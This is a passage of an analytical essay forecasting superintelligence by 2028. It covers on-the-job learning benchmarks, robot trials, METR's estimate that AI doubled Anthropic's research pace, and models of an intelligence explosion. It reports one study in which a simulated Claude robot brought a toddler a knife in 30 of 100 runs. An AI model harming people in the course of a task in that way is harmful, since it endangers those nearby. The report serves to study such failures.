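The most promising reply is that a SAR could discover how to learn from far fewer examples. We know this is possible because human specialists become experts after some thousands of cases and a tiny fraction of the reading that a language model gets. Todd argues that finding more efficient learning algorithms is probably a checkable task and could take as little as a year. Researchers could, for instance, measure how much less data a new method needs to reach the same score. The definition of TED-AI also helps because it allows preparation time, so the system doesn't have to know every job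 beforehand.

The weakness of those measurements is that they would mostly cover subjects with quick answers. A method that learned programming from a handful of examples might be no better than others at learning to tell when a client is about to leave. To find out, the company would have to test the method on slow, ambiguous work, which would bring back some of the delay that quick tests avoid.

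Even on Todd's optimistic view, existing trends would take about four more years to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks, which means around the end of 2030. Getting there by the end of 2028 would probably require discovering a much more efficient learning method by early that year, to leave time to gather data in other fields, train on it and test the result.

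## Can AI learn on the job and act in the physical world?

People already learn in the efficient way that superintelligence by 2028 seems to require. A new employee makes mistakes, notices what works and is usually good at the job within months. People also learn by handling things, as when a child finds out which cups break. Language models were built without either ability, and some sceptics think the lack of one or the other is the main obstacle to superintelligence.

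### How a model with fixed weights remembers

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it has to store what it learns somewhere else. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience, puts every kind of learning into one formula:

(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*).

θ is the model's weights, *s* is whatever the system stores outside them, *e* is new experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns *e* into updates. Primes mark the values after the update. If the weights are fixed, θ′ = θ, and the agent can improve only through *s*.

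The simplest approach is for the developer to keep every instruction, mistake and correction in the context, the text the model reads before it writes the next token. But a context has a maximum length, and long ones take a lot of computation because the standard design compares each token with all the earlier ones. A context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

When the context fills up, the agent can write a summary and continue from it, or save notes in files for later sessions. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), for example, agents work through 100 related tasks, get feedback after each one, and can write or revise reusable "skills" for the next. Notes take few resources to make and a person can check them, but they contain only the information the agent selected.

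Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can capture habits that are hard to put into words. But it usually takes many examples and can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers have known about this overwriting, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

### Patel's saxophone student

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a June essay on his site, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), that none of this amounts to learning a job. He said he had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. The models were mediocre at these tasks. He could have accepted that in a new employee, but the models never got better. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, a model would start making good suggestions, but the improvement was gone by the next session. Summaries of earlier work didn't solve the problem. Claude Code,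 Anthropic's coding agent, would undo a hard-won improvement to a program because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No set of instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play Charlie Parker at the first attempt. He gave even odds that AI would learn office jobs as easily as people do by 2032. (His dates have since moved: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that he now expects superintelligence by 2030.)

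An *AI 2027* co-author replied that there was about an even chance of AI learning on the job by the end of 2028. Companies could start crudely, by retraining a model on records of its own work every week and eventually every day, and AI researchers would then find a better method. The forecast depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, so anyone who doubts that speed-up has little reason to accept the date.

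Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether people and AI models learn in fundamentally different ways. He argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt thought ordinary retraining would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks if somebody turned it into an easy-to-use product.

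Greenblatt also gave a reason to expect human-like learning to arrive late. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,000 lifetimes. If models learned as much per operation as people do, existing chips would produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. He therefore expected companies to automate AI research first, using methods that learn less efficiently.

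That matters for an argument Patel made later in 2025, recorded in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), that either models will soon learn on the job, in which case companies are wasting money training them in skills such as using Excel, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent. But a company could automate AI research without a model that can pick up any job, by paying once to train a model for that research, however inefficiently, and then running thousands of copies. The argument has more force against superintelligence itself, which has to cover virtually all cognitive tasks, including many that no company would find worth training a model for specially.

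### What the tests of 2026 found

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate learning from general ability. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing conventions, such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers these conventions can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

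The researchers run each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Across the six tasks, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in context, achieved about 25% of the improvement possible from experience. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have made the same gain, 15 of the 60 points available. The same model gained only 18% when it kept notes instead, and one system built to manage memories gained less than 9% while costing more than any other. Agents often repeated early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

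These results support the view that longer contexts will help, since keeping everything worked better than choosing what to keep. They don't show that keeping everything would work for a whole job, because 40 questions produce far less text than six months in an office. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same role, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

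Those scores understate how well agents do on individual assignments, because an agent that fails one also forfeits every later assignment in the ladder. An agent with a steady 75% chance at each step would finish about 24% of the ladders and pass about 46% of the assignments, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. So there is no clear sign that Opus 5 improved as it went along, although later assignments may have been harder, which would hide any improvement. The effect of feedback is more discouraging. Agents that failed an assignment got an explanation of what was wrong and one chance to fix it, but this raised the typical system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

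Both tests kept the model's weights fixed, so they are evidence about learning from contexts and notes, not about retraining, which Patel's critics were counting on. A company that retrained a model on each customer's work would need a separate set of weights for each customer or permission to mix their records, and a law firm might refuse to share its clients' files. Because the definition of TED-AI includes preparation time, a system could meet it through repeated, expensive retraining and still learn nothing from an afternoon's work. That route seems more likely by 2028 than learning as people do.

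### Does understanding need a body?

Some critics think AI has a more basic problem than memory. They argue that words mean something to people because people can connect them to things they have seen, touched and used, and that a system that has only processed words lacks this connection, which is called grounding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition would lead only to more symbols.

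Today's leading models also train on images, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A video of someone lifting a pan doesn't record how heavy the pan was or how hard the person gripped it. It also shows only what happened, whereas someone handling the pan can try a different grip and compare the results.

Robot tests show some of what this kind of training can miss. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulation, RoboColiseum, in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could evidently follow the advice, but hadn't thought of it unprompted.

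*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming version of the same gap. The researchers tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real rates would be lower, but a model that gives sound advice in writing can still fail to apply it when controlling a robot.

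The latest rankings are hard to reconcile with the strongest claim, that a system without a body can't understand the physical world at all. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-testing company Playground, reports that general language models now hold the top two places in the company's index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Playground suspects that AI companies have been training these language models on robot control, because GPT-6.2 Astra ranks far higher than its coding skill would predict. If so, text and pictures weren't enough by themselves, but companies could supply what was missing fairly quickly. Models built for robots are still better at handling objects. In RoboColiseum, one of them beat all four language models at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

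### A car factory and a toy piano

Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*), along with a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins, in the order the production line needed them, and put them into the matching containers. One model tracked the overall job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

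The trial took place in real factories, which makes it stronger evidence than a simulation, but it covered one repetitive job, and the model had several weeks of extra training first. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot that handled one a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. The model is much less dependable at some other tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had never managed to close the toolbox or sweep up the rubbish.

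Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests a wider range of skills, but only in simulation. Language models control a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include delivering checkmate on a chessboard, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart arriving on a conveyor, carrying a box to a shelf, making pour-over coffee, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

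Forty of its 61 successes came from the piano, abacus, conveyor and walking tasks, which it completed every time. It succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Simulation also leaves out worn joints, broken dishes and people who get in the way.

The toy piano task closely resembles Patel's saxophone lesson. A model practises five times and can keep only the notes and code it has written. A fresh copy then reads these files and has to play a given melody in a new room. Most models played the whole melody in most episodes, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every episode. The files can include a working program for moving the fingers, which the next copy can run, whereas Patel's comparison assumed that a beginner could get only advice from them. Pressing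 the right keys on a toy is much easier than playing jazz, and the dishwasher results suggest that such files help much less when every plate needs a slightly different grip.

Language models are also slow and expensive at controlling real robots. Playground reports that the best model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in one benchmark, and each completed task takes around 30 minutes and costs $115. If progress continued for a year at its pace since September, the best model would finish nine in ten at about $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection depends heavily on two models released eight days apart, so it deserves little weight.

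### Experiments that take real time

The usual definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive tasks, so a forecast of superintelligence by 2028 could be right even if robots are still clumsy. Clumsy robots wouldn't necessarily slow laboratory science much either, because an AI could design experiments and ask human technicians to carry them out, as senior scientists do now.

The experiment itself may still be slow. In the standard test of whether a drug causes cancer, rats take it for about two years, so a test that started in December 2026 would end in December 2028. Running more tests at once helps only when they don't depend on one another. If each round of experiments takes three months and its results determine the next, a laboratory can complete eight rounds in 25 months, whether it tests ten materials in each round or ten thousand.

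Better researchers can shorten some of these waits. For example, engineers heat a plastic to see how it will age. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C increase, so at 40°C above normal, ten years of ageing takes about seven and a half months. This works only if heat speeds up the same damage that normal use would cause, and checking that can require a slow test.

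Computer models can replace other experiments entirely. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to spend months or years working out in the laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had determined in about half a century of experiments. Few questions about new drugs or machines have that much experimental data for a model to learn from.

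Human experts also have to wait for tests on rats and plastics, so an AI could be a far better drug designer than any of them without having finished developing a drug. But if it needs new experimental results to become that good, it will get only a few rounds of them before the end of 2028. In fields like medicine and materials, a claim of superintelligence at that point would therefore rest on how well the AI predicted results that people already had and on any short experiments it had time to run.

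## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI research avoids most of these delays, and AI companies have strong reasons to use their own models for it. If AI speeds up any field enough to matter by 2028, it should be this one, and some effect should already be visible.

The apparent size of the speedup depends on the measure used. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work because of AI. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in some earlier period. Suppose a researcher spends a day coding an experiment, waits three days for chips to become available and then runs it for a week. If AI cuts the coding to an hour, that step is about eight times faster, but the result arrives after ten days instead of eleven.

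### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall acceleration comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR never tried them itself. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

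Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

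When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case combining models from different companies would distort the trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the newer internal models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Public models alone leave that possibility open. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

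Factors other than AI can also speed up research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports, but it thinks other non-AI factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace doubled, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

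Outsiders can't check that guess. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The public evidence is therefore an index with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.9 and the judgment of evaluators who saw more. Their judgment should carry some weight, since METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and some of its staff had expected less. But it can't narrow the range much for anyone who hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

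Anthropic's public statements had been more reassuring. In its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

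The company meets that threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of overall progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and concludes from METR's study that Anthropic had already met it.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

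Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than two. Cotra starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier.

The compute multiplier measures the gain from better methods. A new training method that reaches the same result with half the computing power doubles the multiplier.

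Suppose training compute and the multiplier from better methods each used to double once a year, so effective compute doubled twice a year. For effective compute to double four times a year while training compute still doubles once, the multiplier must double three times, which means methods must improve three times as fast as before. If better methods had supplied two-thirds of past growth instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

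The next step concerns where better methods come from. Researchers need ideas and working code, which take labour, and they need computing power to test them. Cotra assumes the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour uplift would have to be 4x to double the rate of progress and 9x to triple it.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. But staff numbers are still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference, and the uplift must keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months of faster progress.

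Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, because ten people working on one problem rarely get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved that uplift by hiring any number of people.

Each step in this derivation compounds the uncertainty of the one before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. If better methods had supplied only a quarter of past growth, they would have to improve five times as fast to double total growth, which would require a labour uplift of 25. METR's lower estimate of overall acceleration, 1.3, would require an uplift of only about 2.6 if methods supplied half of past growth.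 A modest change in the estimate of overall acceleration therefore greatly changes the implied uplift.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, used a much lower conversion in a July note for METR (2026), guessing that AI would double overall research progress at an uplift of about 3.5. The disagreement may be partly about what has to double. Doubling research output is easier than doubling growth in capabilities, because capabilities also depend on training compute, and AI help with research work doesn't make compute grow faster.

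Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff say. In October they reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

That figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. A single high vote can distort an average of multiples. If nine people each vote for 3 and one votes for 100, the average is 12.7. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple also encourages high answers, because someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to report being 1,100% more productive, though the two are the same.

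People also tend to generalise from their best examples. Tadepalli reviewed METR's study in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up. But AI speeds up little of Tadepalli's other work by that much.

The best evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work is a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen set of those tasks. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* (2026) reports that they took 19% longer with it.

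The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies, but programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. Those in the trial thought they were finishing in 80% of the time they would have needed without AI, when they were taking 119%, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's estimate of 12 only to 8. But Anthropic's staff could be wrong by much more, because they had to imagine doing their present jobs without tools they use all day, whereas the programmers were judging small effects on familiar tasks.

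METR then ran a follow-up trial, and newer data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested that AI was now making developers faster. But many developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it, so the trial tended to miss the tasks where AI helped most. Recruiting a comparison group gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

Even an accurate report of speed can overstate the benefit, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might now use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes rather than days, but without AI they would not have built it at all. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it asked how much more value they created with AI.

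METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What would researchers give up to keep AI?

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount.

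Tadepalli converts these answers with a model by Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Losing 30% of compute multiplies progress by 0.7^0.45, or about 0.85. An uplift of 1.34 would offset that, since 1.34^0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 1. The headcount conversion implicitly assumes that output grows with only the square root of headcount, so having 40% fewer people is equivalent to a slowdown by a factor of 1/√0.6, or 1.29. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress only 10–12% faster.

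The same arithmetic in reverse implies that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best models. Tadepalli finds that absurd and expects Anthropic's researchers to agree.

The 98% figure is less damaging than it looks, because it follows from the square-root rule. If extra researchers add so little, then losing most of them also takes little away, with or without AI. Nobody has tested such a rule on a company that lost 49 of every 50 researchers. The 91% figure is harder to dismiss. One Anthropic researcher told METR that compute was now one of the two things holding the work back, which a researcher would be unlikely to say if the work could continue with much less of it.

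The figure of 1.3, however, compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already a useful coding assistant. METR compares October 2026 with a period that ended before GPT-5.2 came out. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times faster than in that period, the full uplift would be about 2. The figure is also a median, so it doesn't show whether some researchers gain far more than their colleagues, and people may be reluctant to tell their employer that they would trade away two-fifths of their team. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably above 1.3.

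Greenblatt applied a similar test earlier this year, when Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them 4x more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether the company would value AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without it. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely. The question is useful because answering it requires counting the parts of the job that AI doesn't help with.

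### Code, experiments and the tasks that Claude leads

On 18 November, OpenAI published data about its own research. Grendel1209 (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, summarises the charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. Researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July, and each contributor was changing about eight times as many lines of code. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing.

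Grendel1209 sees this as evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI doubles the pace of research, it should do so at OpenAI too. A shortage of chips for experiments would explain the flat line, because more code then wouldn't produce many more results. Researchers may also now be running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would miss. OpenAI also tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which is a better guide than either count because it measures the models the research produces.

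The figures for agent use are even weaker evidence of results. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, according to Udinmwen. Over 250 working days, that would come to nearly $6 million each, so the company evidently values what its heaviest users get from them. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) treats OpenAI's three agent workdays per human workday as three days' work, but that figure measures only how long the agents ran. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures.

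Lines of code are still some evidence about uplift. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding, and each result needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would then only double the researcher's results, and therefore their code. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code for the second quarter of 2026, so either its researchers have changed how they work, perhaps by running code-heavy experiments they would once have skipped, or much of the new code is worth little. Kwa concluded that the uplift was plausibly above 2. But one reader of Kwa's note replied that, in their experience, AI lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

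Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its successors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company sorted about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a six-level scale, from no AI to full autonomy.

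By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

Having Claude rate Claude is an obvious weakness, though a constant bias would not by itself produce a rise from 1% to 26% in six months. A bigger problem is converting that share into a speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else had changed, researchers would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times faster. To be ten times faster, they would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. That work includes deciding what to study and talking to colleagues, where a sevenfold speed-up is hard to imagine.

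### Did extra chips do part of the work?

Cotra's derivation assumes that experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train final models, but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute almost certainly did grow faster. When AI lets researchers set up more experiments, chips to run them on become more valuable, and a sensible company would supply more. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any uplift from AI.

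Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works out how the credit would then divide. If AI makes researchers *K* times faster and the company also multiplies experiment compute by *K*, software progress rises by

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*.

Labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI's help with labour and 36% for extra compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

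This assumes that both expand evenly, but extra chips may become harder to get as a company takes more of them from training and from paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, gives Tadepalli's answer. For AI to account for the full 80%, either the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the shift that made sense a year after the speed-up began. Remarks by Anthropic's staff suggest that the number of experiments did increase. One said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked.

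METR may have counted differently. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made it useful, then AI did cause the extra progress, including the part that came from the added chips. Both descriptions can then be correct, but they lead to different forecasts. A company that raises the share of its computing power used for experiments from 40% to 80% can't do so again, so any gain from shifting chips to experiments is temporary. To keep experiment compute growing above its old trend, the company has to keep buying more chips than before.

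Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how much its experiment compute has grown since 2024. Without that figure, Tadepalli's claim that the growth was above trend is an inference about what a rational company would do. It is still a more natural assumption than no change from the trend.

### How did Google DeepMind catch up?

If Anthropic has improved its models twice as fast for a year, a competitor still improving at the old rate should have fallen another year of progress behind. Google DeepMind has gained ground instead. Six months ago, according to Tadepalli, its Gemini 3.5 Flash was much weaker than Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 Pro. Its newer models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, now compete with the best. Yet DeepMind's own figures on research automation are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

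One reply is that catching up is easier than leading. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists ways a company can catch up, including copying the leaders' innovations and training on text written by the leaders' models. But the report discusses companies with less computing power than the leaders, whereas Google designs its own chips and runs some of the world's largest data centres. Google may have caught up largely by training bigger models, in which case we could infer little from its progress about how much AI helps Anthropic's research.

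Public models are also a poor guide to companies' internal models. Anthropic's employees use models that outsiders never see, and Tadepalli grants that DeepMind may still be behind on these. DeepMind could also have had a substantial speed-up, since OpenAI's figures are hardly evidence that AI has no effect. DeepMind's return is evidence against the idea that the company with the best internal models is already increasing its lead, but it is only weak evidence about whether AI has made research 1.4 or 2 times faster.

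### Which estimates fit together?

A single formula reproduces Tadepalli's figures to within rounding:

*A* = 1/3 + 2/3 × *L*^0.55 × *X*^0.45.

Here *A* is overall acceleration, *L* is labour uplift and *X* is experiment compute relative to its old trend. The first term is the contribution of training compute, which hasn't sped up. The table shows the uplift needed for several values of *A*.

| Overall acceleration | Uplift needed if experiment compute is on trend | Uplift needed if it is twice the trend |
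|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 (METR's judgement) | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 12.4 | 7.1 |

OpenAI's trade-offs fit the table's second row with extra chips, and the Slack polls fit the last row without extra chips. So 1.3 and 12 each fit a consistent account of the same year, and the formula doesn't determine which is correct. The formula also leaves out the effect of easy ideas running out, which would raise every figure in the table.

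An uplift between 2 and 5 still fits the evidence best, and the extremes are less likely. An uplift of 12 depends on the kind of self-report that has misled people before, and on Anthropic not having changed its experiment compute while its researchers became far more productive. An uplift of 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, and it would mean that most of METR's team drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence they saw. An uplift of 2 to 5 would still be a large effect for tools that led under 1% of the work at Anthropic in February.

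Even the low estimates mean that AI is noticeably speeding up AI research, so the second step in the argument for 2028 has begun. But if progress stayed at twice the old rate, the 25 months to the end of 2028 would bring a little over four years of progress at the old rate. At 1.4 times, they would bring just under three. Anyone who expects superintelligence by then must think either that it was already within about four years at the old rate or that the speed-up will keep growing.

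## Would the speed-up compound into an intelligence explosion?

The speed-up will keep growing only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this would happen, because a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this doesn't follow, because the next machine may be harder to design than the last. Yudkowsky had already identified the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the return on reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

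### A loop with three stages

Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, divides the loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Any stage can be weak. Suppose a new model doubles research labour. If the researchers have to share the same chips, total effort might rise by only 40%. If the easy ideas have gone, that extra effort might improve the next model by only 10%, and the loop would die out.

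A simple model gives the exact condition. Let *E* be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI, and let *S* be the quality of the software, so that doubling *S* halves the computing power needed for a given result. Suppose that

*S* = *E*^*r*.

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Doubling the quality of the software requires accumulated effort to grow by 41% if *r* is 2, and 2.7-fold if *r* is 0.7.

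Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that labour grows in proportion to *S*, while the number of chips stays fixed. New effort then arrives at a rate proportional to

*S*^*a*,

where *a* is the weight of labour against experiment compute. If *a* is 1, doubling the labour doubles the effort and the shortage of chips doesn't matter. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the labour raises effort by only 41%.

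Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the previous one, but effort arrives 2^*a* times as fast. The time for each doubling is therefore

2^(1/*r* − *a*)

times the time for the one before. Progress accelerates if this factor is below 1, which happens only when *r* × *a* is greater than 1. The table shows three cases, each starting with a doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| *r* | *a* | Each doubling takes | Result after 25 months |
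|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 times as long as the last | infinite, from month 15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | as long as the last | software 47 times better |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 times as long as the last | software 12 times better |

Software quality cannot become infinite, so the infinity in the top row means that some limit missing from the model would constrain growth before month 15.

A company that automated all its research would move to a faster pace whatever the values of *r* and *a*. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates again. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising after that first jump. The condition on *r* × *a* determines whether it does, or whether it holds steady or falls back.

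### How quickly do the easy ideas run out?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill did this for three subfields of AI, measuring labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, high enough for an explosion if chips don't matter.

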